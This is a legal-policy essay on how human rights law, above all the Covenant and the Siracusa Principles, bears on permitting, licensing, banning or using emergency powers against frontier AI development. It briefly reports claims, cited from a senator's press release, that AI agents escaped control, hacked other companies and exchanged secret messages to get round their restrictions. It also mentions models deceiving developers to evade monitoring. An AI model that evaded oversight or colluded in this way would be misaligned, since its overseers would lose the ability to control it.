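The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also gives a case in which the new medicine adds only 20 years, which lowers the limit to 33% because 60 years replaces 1,400 in the formula. His calculation counts only people now alive, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warned that it omits other important factors. A government that cited the 97% figure as an acceptable risk would be misusing it.

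The simple formula also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, his model offers a less risky route. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the danger faster than ordinary deaths accumulate. He usually recommends launching at once if the initial risk is low, but at higher risk the best delay is typically a few years. It becomes much longer only if the risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

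Another possibility is to build specialised systems. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins can help find drugs without being able to run a business or copy itself to another computer. A health ministry that justified frontier development by pointing to future cures should have to explain why such systems would not be enough. It might have a good answer, because general-purpose models can plan experiments and combine knowledge from many fields, and slower progress would mean more deaths. About 62 million people now die each year, but nobody can promise that faster AI would prevent even a tenth of those deaths. The government would therefore have to estimate how many more lives the riskier route would save than the safer one.

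### Protection against other catastrophes

AI might also protect people from a pandemic, a war or another dangerous technology. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that AI could help people assess the risks of biotechnology and nanotechnology, which were also advancing quickly. Bostrom expects that superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war.

His claim is about *aligned* superintelligence, meaning a system that reliably does what people want. A government cannot use it to justify the risk of losing control, because the benefit comes only if control is not lost. The argument works better for models that people can already control. If such a model can find weaknesses in hospital software or speed up vaccine design, delaying it could lead to deaths.

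A state often has safer ways to protect its people. It could give the model to hospitals, vaccine researchers and software maintainers first and withhold it from the general public. It could also strengthen disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment, neither of which requires a frontier model. These measures would not stop every threat, but a state that had neglected them could hardly claim to need a more dangerous technology.

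### Rivals who would continue anyway

Governments often say that if they stop developing AI, someone worse will continue. McGinnis argued that AI is so central to military power that holding it back would empower "the worst nations on earth". If he is right, a national ban would leave the danger in place and shift development to less careful countries.

This defence has some legal force. The duty to protect life requires reasonable measures, and a measure that would save nobody is hard to call reasonable. A tribunal would probably not order a single country to halt AI development if the evidence showed that a rival would build the same system a month later.

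In climate cases, courts have been less willing to accept that a state may continue because others will. The Dutch Supreme Court held in Urgenda (2019) that the Netherlands' small share of the world's emissions did not excuse it from its duty to reduce them. But every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, whereas restraint by one AI developer may achieve nothing if another builds a system that kills everyone. Urgenda is therefore weaker authority against this defence than it looks. It applies better to misuse, because each dangerous model that a state keeps from terrorists removes one way of killing people.

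Competition also creates part of the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as an AI risk because developers and states racing for advantage are more likely to release unsafe systems. A government that speeds up to beat a rival gives the rival a reason to speed up too, and each can then use the other's development to excuse its own.

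*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race to develop frontier AI as a collective action problem. Even developers who fear a catastrophe gain little by stopping alone. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is in the race, has indicated that he takes part because he believes it would happen without him. The paper's proposed solution is coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

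An agreement is therefore the less risky option, and a state that blames its rivals should be able to show that it tried to negotiate one. Paragraph 66 is a partial precedent, since it calls on states to respect their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. But that duty already existed in other international law, and states have accepted no equivalent for AI.

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), McGinnis argued that an international agreement to restrict AI development could not work because it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify that nobody in another country is pursuing forbidden research. He has a point about research, which may need only a few people and little equipment. But training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find, although better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed.

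Even if no agreement were possible, the rivalry defence would excuse a government only for not adopting measures that would slow its country down. It would not justify failing to inspect its own laboratories, require companies to report escapes or protect the most dangerous models from theft, which would preserve the country's lead.

### Certain benefits and speculative risks

McGinnis also contrasts AI's certain benefits with its uncertain existential risks, an argument that does not depend on what rivals do. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, he argues that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. He prefers to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which would also improve knowledge of the dangers.

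The certain benefits, however, come mostly from AI that already exists or carries little risk of catastrophe. A hospital that uses a model to read scans would still have it if the government delayed a more powerful one. To justify the additional risk of the more powerful model, a government would need to show what benefits that model would add, and those benefits are also a forecast. McGinnis compares the proven benefits of AI as a whole with the unproven danger of only the most advanced models.

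McGinnis proposes subsidizing safe research as a less risky route, but this raises the same difficulty as regulation. If officials cannot tell which research is dangerous, they will also struggle to tell which is safe enough to fund. McGinnis could answer that a mistaken grant wastes money, while a mistaken ban blocks a discovery. That is a good reason to start with subsidies, but not to rely on them alone, since funding safe research does not stop anyone from doing dangerous research.

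An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticises the broader claim that officials should ignore catastrophic AI risks because those risks are uncertain, pointing out that regulators have dealt with uncertain risks in other fields. Druzin and colleagues explain that even Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis relies on, does not advocate a full cost-benefit analysis for potentially catastrophic risks. He wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective way of reducing them.

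This supports modest measures more clearly than sweeping ones. A government that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can pay for independent tests or train inspectors without slowing innovation much. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, argues that governments should build this capacity now because it takes a long time to develop, and if they wait for the uncertainty to end, they may have too little time to prepare. McGinnis's argument does not defeat that proposal, because the proposal allows development to continue.

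### Can losing control ever be proportionate?

Druzin and colleagues make a much stronger claim against development. They argue that even legitimate goals such as medical research or national defence could never be justifiable if pursuing them unintentionally led humanity to lose control of the technology and bring about its own extinction. They call such an outcome inherently disproportionate.

A government has to decide whether to allow frontier AI development before it knows the outcome, so proportionality depends on the risk at the time of the decision, including how likely a disaster was and what the state did to prevent it. Almost any activity looks disproportionate if one considers only its worst result. The death of fifty passengers in a crash is disproportionate to the convenience of a bus service, yet running buses is proportionate because crashes are rare and the operator can make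 them rarer. The argument from inherent disproportion is correct about the outcome, since no medicine is worth the death of everyone who might take it, but it leaves out the probability of that outcome.

Druzin and colleagues consider a scenario in which the existential threat has already come true, and they conclude only that the state should take precautions. That conclusion is reasonable, but a disproportionate outcome in that scenario does not establish that allowing frontier AI is unlawful now.

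Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability avoids this mistake but creates another. If a hypothetical AI project has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the expected toll is 8.2 million deaths. If the project is also expected to save 10 million lives, the net benefit is 1.8 million lives, and by this calculation the government should approve it. But the answer reverses once the risk exceeds about 0.12%, and no one can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system that precisely.

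A rights-based test also requires the government to consider whether it could have avoided the risk. Suppose another year of testing would cut the risk to 0.01%, but 500,000 people whom the project would have saved would die during the delay. The extra testing would lower the expected toll by 7.38 million, far more than the number who would die waiting. The faster route would still save more lives than it took on average, but it would be unnecessary. If the ministry were running the project itself, that choice could be arbitrary. If a company were running it, a government that did not require the extra testing would struggle to show due diligence.

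The other difference is who bears the risk. In the example, every person on Earth faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, which is more than the 0.05% to 0.08% annual chance of death that Bostrom gives for a healthy person in their early twenties. The 10 million beneficiaries might all live in countries rich enough to buy the medicine. The arithmetic is the same wherever they live, but a Covenant right belongs to each person, and the survival of someone in one country does not compensate someone who dies in another. If AI cured ageing for everybody, as Bostrom hopes, this objection would be much weaker.

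This does not mean that rights forbid every tiny risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems should treat rights as constraints on their other goals. They argue that such rules would not paralyse a system, because courts impose a high but finite penalty when a violation occurs, and people can plan for that penalty and still take small risks. That reasoning works for a faulty car but not for human extinction, because no court would be left to impose the penalty. A state would therefore have to apply the constraint before the system runs.

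The patient in Bostrom's comparison can accept or refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

Article 6 does not require a state to obtain the consent of everyone put at risk. The Covenant does forbid medical or scientific experiments on anyone without their free consent, and the Siracusa Principles list this among the protections that no state may suspend (paragraph 58). But that rule protects the subjects of an experiment, and applying it to everyone an AI project might endanger would be another analogy. An elected parliament can approve risks on behalf of its own voters, as the judges in the Kalkar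 case accepted. But the United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if Congress approved a project that might kill everyone, about 96% of the people at risk would have had no vote.

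## Could a state justify restricting or halting AI development?

Under the Siracusa Principles, a government must justify a restriction on AI only if the restriction limits someone's Covenant rights. A ban on publishing a model probably does, but many rules for AI companies may not.

### Which rights an AI rule might limit

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, which clearly covers a paper on a new training method. Code is slightly harder to classify, because programmers read it and machines run it. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment covers the source code of encryption software, since programmers use code to exchange ideas. The UN Human Rights Committee could reason the same way, because its General Comment 34 extends article 19 to all forms of expression, including electronic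 ones.

Model weights are less like ordinary speech than a paper is, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument and most people who download them want to run the model. But some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and publishing them is one way of sharing scientific results. A tribunal would probably accept that publishing weights is expression but let the state restrict it more readily than publishing a paper, because a model might do much of the work that a paper's reader would still have to do.

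It is hard to argue that article 19 protects a company that trains a model and publishes nothing. The best argument for protecting training comes from a separate treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966. Under its article 15, states undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research, which naturally includes experiments, and everyone has the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. States may limit these rights only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee that monitors the treaty accepted in its General Comment 25 (2020) that states should take precautions against harm that threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. It added that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress, so both a government restricting AI training and a researcher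 opposing the restriction could cite the comment.

The right to science has little legal force against American laws because the United States signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. China has ratified that covenant but only signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. According to paragraph 14 of the UN Economic and Social Council copy of the Siracusa Principles, a state that has ratified both may not use the limitation clauses of the civil and political Covenant to weaken stronger protections in its other international obligations.

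Enforcing a limit on training could also affect privacy, because a government has to know who is using large amounts of computing power. Requiring data centres to report how many operations each customer runs would reveal little about anyone's private life, and far less than reading customers' files to see what they are training. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and in Toonen v. Australia (1994) the Human Rights Committee interpreted this to require that any interference be proportionate and necessary. Officials should therefore start with the number of operations and read customers' files only when that number justifies it.

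Freedom of association (article 22) matters less. If a state closed a non-profit research institute, the institute's members could complain that the state had limited this freedom, but it is doubtful whether the shareholders of a commercial laboratory could. The Covenant contains no right to property or to run a business, so a state does not breach it merely by causing investors to lose money.

### Individuals hold these rights, not companies

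General Comment 31, the Human Rights Committee's 2004 comment on states' general obligations, treats individuals as the holders of Covenant rights. A company cannot complain to the Committee that a state has violated its freedom of expression, but a person can complain about a measure aimed at a company if it violates that person's own rights.

Allan Singer, who ran a stationery business in Montreal, challenged a Quebec law that barred him from using English on the signs outside his shop. Canada objected that he was claiming rights for his company, but the UN Human Rights Committee let the case proceed because freedom of expression is inseparable from the person. In 1994 it found a violation. In the related case of Ballantyne v. Canada (1993), it had said that Quebec could protect French less restrictively by requiring signs in both languages.

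OpenAI or Anthropic therefore could not bring a complaint about an AI law, but an engineer could if the law barred her from publishing her results. If the law cancelled a colleague's training project, the colleague would have a weaker claim, because article 19 does not entitle anyone to use an employer's computers. Fining a company for failing to report an accident might not limit any Covenant right, in which case the state would not have to justify the fine under the Siracusa Principles.

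The people with the strongest claims against such restrictions mostly work outside the big companies. They include academics, independent programmers who publish models for anyone to download, and users who run those models at home. A law aimed at a few large companies can accidentally limit these people's rights if it covers everyone. Large companies have a better chance in American courts, because the US Constitution protects corporate speech.

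### The grounds in each article

The grounds on which a state may rely differ from one article to the next.

| Right | AI rule that might limit it | Accepted grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expression (article 19) | Ban on publishing research, code or weights | Rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health, morals |
| Association (article 22) | Closing a research group | Rights and freedoms of others, national security, public safety, public order, public health, morals |
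| Privacy (article 17) | Monitoring the use of computing power | No list, but the interference must be lawful and not arbitrary |
| Science (article 15 of the economic, social and cultural Covenant) | Ban on an experiment | General welfare in a democratic society |

Legislators usually describe AI laws as safety measures, but article 19 does not list public safety as a ground for restricting expression. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the state can rely on public health instead. It might also rely on national security if a hostile group threatened the country with the pathogen. National security is a poor fit for loss of control, because a malfunctioning AI system is not obviously a use or threat of force. Public order would be a better ground if a system might disable the power grid.

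The aim of protecting the rights of others would cover both misuse and loss of control, because both threaten people's lives. This aim is legitimate even if Druzin and colleagues are wrong about how far the duty to protect life extends, because a state may do more to protect life than it is obliged to.

Other common motives for AI laws are not on the list. A government cannot restrict a researcher's expression to help domestic companies beat foreign ones, or because it dislikes how rich the companies' owners are.

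### Published safety frameworks and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The act may limit freedom of expression, but it also strengthens it by protecting employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' November 2026 report on the law, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

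Both laws are published statutes of general application, and a company can easily check whether its revenue exceeds the threshold. The term "critical safety incident" is more likely to be hard to apply. Writing about a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to an American law on reporting cyberattacks. Congress passed that law in 2022, and four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies must report.

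California and New York have at least defined what counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their definitions with the one in a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the draft, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the draft leaves out. In California, a developer whose model escaped without hurting anyone might therefore have to report the escape only if the model had used deception. This limit reduces the burden on developers, but officials may not hear about near misses that would help them prevent a disaster.

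The aim of both laws is legitimate, and the restriction is slight. SB 53 lets a company withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, and the company can defend itself in a civil action. An engineer required to help write a report could hardly claim that the state had silenced her. If these laws limit a Covenant right at all, they comfortably satisfy the Siracusa criteria.

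The more serious complaint is that disclosure does too little. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to call for mandatory independent audits. They argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Their claim matters for the requirement to use the least intrusive means, because a state that wants a stricter law has to explain why disclosure is not enough. Although a letter from campaign groups cannot settle whether disclosure is enough, records of what companies reported and left out might.

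Much also depends on how officials apply the disclosure laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. If regulators read the frameworks, ask questions and check the answers, disclosure may reduce risk enough to make a harsher measure unnecessary, but the case for one gets stronger if they only file the frameworks.

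### Power to block a release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Congress has not passed it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. Three months earlier, Schiff (2026) had made a general case for federal rules in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He warned that developers were losing control of AI agents and called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

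A refusal would be a commercial setback for a company selling access to its model, but it would not limit a Covenant right. If a university group wanted to publish its model's weights, the same refusal would restrict the group's expression in advance, and the state would have to justify it to the group.

**Basis in law.** A statute that let a regulator refuse any model it considered "too dangerous" would give officials the unfettered discretion that the Human Rights Committee rejects. A statute that listed the dangers, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and required the regulator to publish its tests would probably be acceptable, even if the tests changed as the science improved.

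**Legitimate aim.** The regulator could use its power only against the dangers for which the legislature granted it. It could not block a safe model because the model's answers embarrassed the government.

Licensing fits the necessity criterion better than a general ban does, because officials examine one model at a time. A test in which a model guided novices through the hard steps of making a pathogen would be the kind of specific evidence General Comment 34 requires.

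Testing takes time, however, and the law has to provide for what happens if the regulator is late. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the government evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluation was unfinished by a deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would protect nobody. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, the agency would be banning models without any evidence against them. Allowing a short extension, which the regulator would have to justify to a court, would avoid both results.

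A state must use the least intrusive means that would address the danger, and refusing to approve a model is often more than the danger requires. If a model is dangerous only when anyone can obtain its weights and remove its safeguards, the regulator could forbid publication of the weights but let people use the model through a service the developer controls. It could also restrict one capability to approved laboratories. A law that offered only approval or refusal would push officials towards unnecessary refusals.

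**Challenge and remedy.** A developer facing restrictions needs written reasons and a right of appeal to an independent court. Some of the evidence may be dangerous to publish, since explaining how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else design one. The judge could hear that evidence in private, with a specialist representing the developer's interests. This would be less fair than an open hearing, but fairer than a refusal without reasons.

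A law with these features should pass. Its main defect is that control over releases comes too late if a model escapes during training or testing. Hashim and colleagues explain that under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could also cap how fast capabilities grow. Such a cap would restrict companies more than a power to block releases, but much less than a halt.

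### Are the terms of a ban clear enough?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law either. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

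Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

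The sponsors base their case on recent failures to control AI systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office dated 3 September, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' computers. In one case, over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar also point out that the three companies had promised to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards, and they compare the proposed prison sentences with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

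Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in an American libertarian magazine, criticizes the bill's drafting. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" characteristic, defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had announced that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the article argues that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have already built.

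Reason's criticism is strongest against the precursor list. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not use public safety or national security to impose vague limitations (paragraphs 31 and 34). "Greatly accelerate" is vague because ordinary code-completion software also accelerates AI research, and nobody has defined how much acceleration counts as great. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether this doubling qualifies as great acceleration.

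The main definition has a similar problem. Deciding whether a system beats people in most domains requires a list of domains, a way to measure performance in each, and a choice between average people and experts as the comparison. A model might outperform most adults on written exams but do worse than any plumber at fixing a leak. Deciding whether a system could overthrow humanity is harder still, because nobody can safely test this fully.

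The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have apparently narrowed the definition already. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their proposal, would have covered systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version is better, but imprisoning someone for 20 years based on it would still be risky.

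No law is perfectly precise, but drivers and judges share enough experience to recognise most cases of dangerous driving without a list of every dangerous manoeuvre. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. The sponsors could fix much of this vagueness by requiring the new department to publish tests and to rule in advance on whether a project is legal.

The temporary pause is much clearer than the permanent ban, because a developer can calculate before starting a training run whether it will reach 10^25 operations. This threshold may be a poor measure of danger, since a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model with less computing, but a developer can still tell how to comply with it.

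Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This objection is weak by itself, because ordinary criminal law punishes reckless killing. The vague definitions make it stronger, since a person can knowingly risk breaking a law only if it is clear what the law forbids.

### Does the danger require a ban?

If Congress fixed the bill's definitions, its aim would be legitimate, because preventing a catastrophe protects other people's right to life. The state would still have to show that a ban was necessary. That requires evidence that the banned system would be dangerous, but not that it has already caused harm. States forbid people to keep nerve agents without waiting for a death, and no one could legislate after human extinction. *Reason*'s objection that the bill appears to target what systems could do, instead of harm they have done,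 is therefore not decisive.

Evidence is hard to provide for a system that does not exist yet. Druzin and colleagues quote an analysis of an earlier California bill, which was meant to reduce harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. Evidence about today's models can support a restriction on slightly more capable ones, particularly if companies cannot control their current ones. It gives weaker support to a restriction on systems that engineers may build decades later by methods nobody has invented.

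The incidents that the sponsors cite are therefore better evidence for a pause than for a permanent ban. They suggest that companies cannot reliably control their present systems, but not that more capable systems can never be controlled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, made the same distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepted that a temporary pause of several years might be needed and wanted an AI agency, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country.

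The sponsors could answer that Congress can repeal a permanent ban whenever it wants, and that the greatest danger would come if a regulator wrongly concluded that superintelligence was safe. This is a serious argument for having the legislature decide when to lift a ban, but it does not justify keeping the ban after good evidence has removed the reason for it. A duty to reconsider the evidence every two years, for example, would make the law much easier to defend.

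The precursor rule is the hardest part to reconcile with the requirement to use the least intrusive means. Reason reports that the rule would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits. A student who downloaded a capable model to study its errors might commit a crime by keeping it. The state would have to explain why it could not regulate only the few organisations able to train such models.

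Congress has narrower options. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only require monitoring. Rep. Whitesides's office says it would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves. The office describes the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted governments to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Monitoring restricts almost nobody, but it would protect people only if someone had the power to act on the findings.

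A ban must also leave the essence of the right intact (paragraph 2). People forbidden to build superintelligence could still write about it, argue for it and campaign to repeal the law. But if prosecutors treated a theoretical paper as "developing" a banned system, the law would also restrict ideas. An explicit exemption for publishing research would prevent most of this, with a narrow exception for material that directly helps someone build a banned system.

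The penalties also call for strong safeguards. The sponsors want a "corporate death penalty" for companies and want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Because a court cannot restore erased weights after a successful appeal, the law should give the owner a hearing before officials erase any weights, with the system switched off and the weights under seal in the meantime.

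Proportionality depends partly on what people would lose. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called the ban a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two. A pause with clear thresholds, a fixed review date and an exemption for publications could probably pass the Siracusa test if the evidence of lost control held up. The bill's own pause has no fixed end, so a government that was slow to staff the new department could prolong it indefinitely. The permanent ban would probably fail because it is unclear, at least when applied to an individual whose expression it restricted.

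### Choosing between the measures

An example with invented figures shows how much the outcome depends on the state's aim. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% without any rules, and each measure lowers it to the level in the table. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for ten years and that the years are independent.

| Measure | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
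|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1% | 9.6% |
| Disclosure | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Power to block releases | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Cap on capabilities | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Halt | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the government wants to keep the yearly risk below 0.5%, the power to block releases would be enough, but disclosure alone would not. The cap and the halt would also meet that target, but paragraph 11 rules them out because they restrict more than the target requires. If the target is 0.1% or lower, blocking releases is not enough, and the cap is the least intrusive means of meeting it, unless the target is so low that only a halt would meet it.

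If the aim is to make the risk "as low as possible", a halt always satisfies paragraph 11, because no milder measure can reach the lowest figure in the table. A government could defend any measure by describing its purpose this way, so paragraph 11 would no longer exclude anything.

Proportionality is then the only check left, and it depends on the size of the catastrophe. Moving from a cap to a halt lowers the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that prevents 5,000 expected deaths a year, and a government might find it hard to show that preventing them outweighs the research, medicine and other benefits lost in a halt. If it would kill all 8.2 billion people, the same reduction prevents 4.1 million expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility can therefore accept the whole Siracusa test and still conclude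 that a halt is proportionate.

Risk from foreign developers can change which measure a government needs. Suppose 0.4 percentage points of the original 1% come from abroad, beyond the law's reach, and each measure cuts the domestic remainder in the same proportion as before. Blocking releases would now leave a total risk of 0.58%, a cap 0.46% and a halt 0.43%. To bring the risk below 0.5%, the government would need the cap, although blocking releases was enough when all the risk was domestic. Even a halt would miss a target of 0.1%, and the government could not justify one by a target it had no chance of meeting. Sanders and Casar partly anticipate this problem by directing the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

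Real estimates would also be much less exact. If experts thought that blocking releases would bring the yearly risk to between 0.1% and 0.7%, nobody could be sure that doing so would meet a target of 0.5%. The state bears the burden of justification, so it could not assume the worst figure just to justify the stricter measure. But requiring the state to wait for a failure makes little sense when one failure could kill millions.

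A government could announce its target for the risk before it compares measures, have independent scientists review the estimates, and name in advance the test results or escapes that would lead it to move from blocking releases to imposing a cap. A researcher could then challenge the target, the estimates or the decision to tighten the rules. She would have much less to challenge if the government promised only to keep the risk as low as possible.

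## Could a state use emergency powers against AI risk?

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend rights in a declared emergency, which is called derogation, but only against a danger that is already happening or about to happen. A government might try to use this power if it expected a court to reject its ban on AI development. A state could probably use it if an AI system were shutting down hospitals, but not for a pause meant to stop anyone from building such a system.

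### The conditions for derogation

A state may derogate from its human rights obligations only during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Paragraph 39 of the UN Economic and Social Council copy of the Siracusa Principles defines such a threat as an exceptional danger, "actual or imminent", that affects the whole population and at least part of the territory. The danger must also threaten people's physical integrity, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights, such as courts. Economic difficulties alone do not count (paragraph 41), so a government could not derogate solely because AI was destroying jobs.

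The government must officially proclaim the emergency (42), using a procedure already set out in national law (43). It must immediately tell the other parties to the Covenant, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is suspending and why (44), and for how long (45). A state that gives no notice may lose defences it could otherwise raise (47).

Each measure must be no more severe, prolonged or geographically broad than strictly necessary (51), and officials must assess each one individually (52). A government might therefore justify a night curfew but not the closure of newspapers in the same emergency. The legislature must review the measures promptly and periodically (55), and the government's judgment that they are necessary is not conclusive (57). Once the emergency ends, the state must restore all rights in full and take steps to compensate people who suffered injustice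 (50).

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out much the same conditions with more authority. The Committee warned that "not every disturbance or catastrophe" qualifies. It thought ordinary restrictions on movement or assembly would generally be enough to deal with events such as natural catastrophes, violent mass demonstrations and major industrial accidents.

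### Political talk of an emergency

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency, but no vote followed. The speech had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

Even a presidential declaration would not by itself be a derogation. American presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies under that act, mostly to impose economic sanctions, without suspending any Covenant right. To suspend one, the United States would also have to notify the other parties and meet the other requirements of article 4.

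Sanders was asking Congress to pass an ordinary law banning superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that Sanders accepted that experts' fears might be misplaced but would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a respectable reason to legislate, but it would not justify a derogation. Sanders also suggested that recent outages in banking, air travel and government communications might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. Evidence that an AI system was causing such breakdowns would bring the country much closer to a legal emergency, but the Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks.

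Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency occurs. Loose talk of emergencies makes this more likely, and the strict conditions in article 4 are a reason to keep the political and legal meanings of "emergency" separate.

### What states did during COVID-19

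Guatemala was the first country to derogate over COVID-19, notifying the UN on 10 March 2020 that it would restrict movement, assembly and demonstrations (Comstock 2026, *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*). Between January 2020 and June 2021, 23 states made 92 derogations from the Covenant, lasting 41 days on average (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss 2024, *Pandemic Pass?*). Guatemala and Peru together made 35 of them. Frequent notices do not necessarily mean harsher measures, since Peru's constitution requires an update every 60 days.

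More than 100 countries declared emergencies, and most of them did not notify the UN of any derogation. *Guidelines for stakeholders to monitor violations of the International Covenant* (Shirane, 2021) gives an earlier count of almost 80 declared emergencies and 18 notifications. A state that kept within ordinary limitations had no derogation to report, so the gap does not prove that all the other states broke the rules.

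In its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (24 April 2020), the UN Human Rights Committee noted that several states had taken measures that seriously affected their obligations without notifying anyone. It told states that had derogated to give notice immediately. The Committee accepted that a state facing widespread contagion could derogate temporarily if this was required to protect the life of the nation, but not if ordinary restrictions would achieve its aims. States were also to replace bans with conditions such as physical distancing where possible. The equivalent in an AI emergency might be to let hospitals keep using models that officials had checked, instead of switching off every model in the country.

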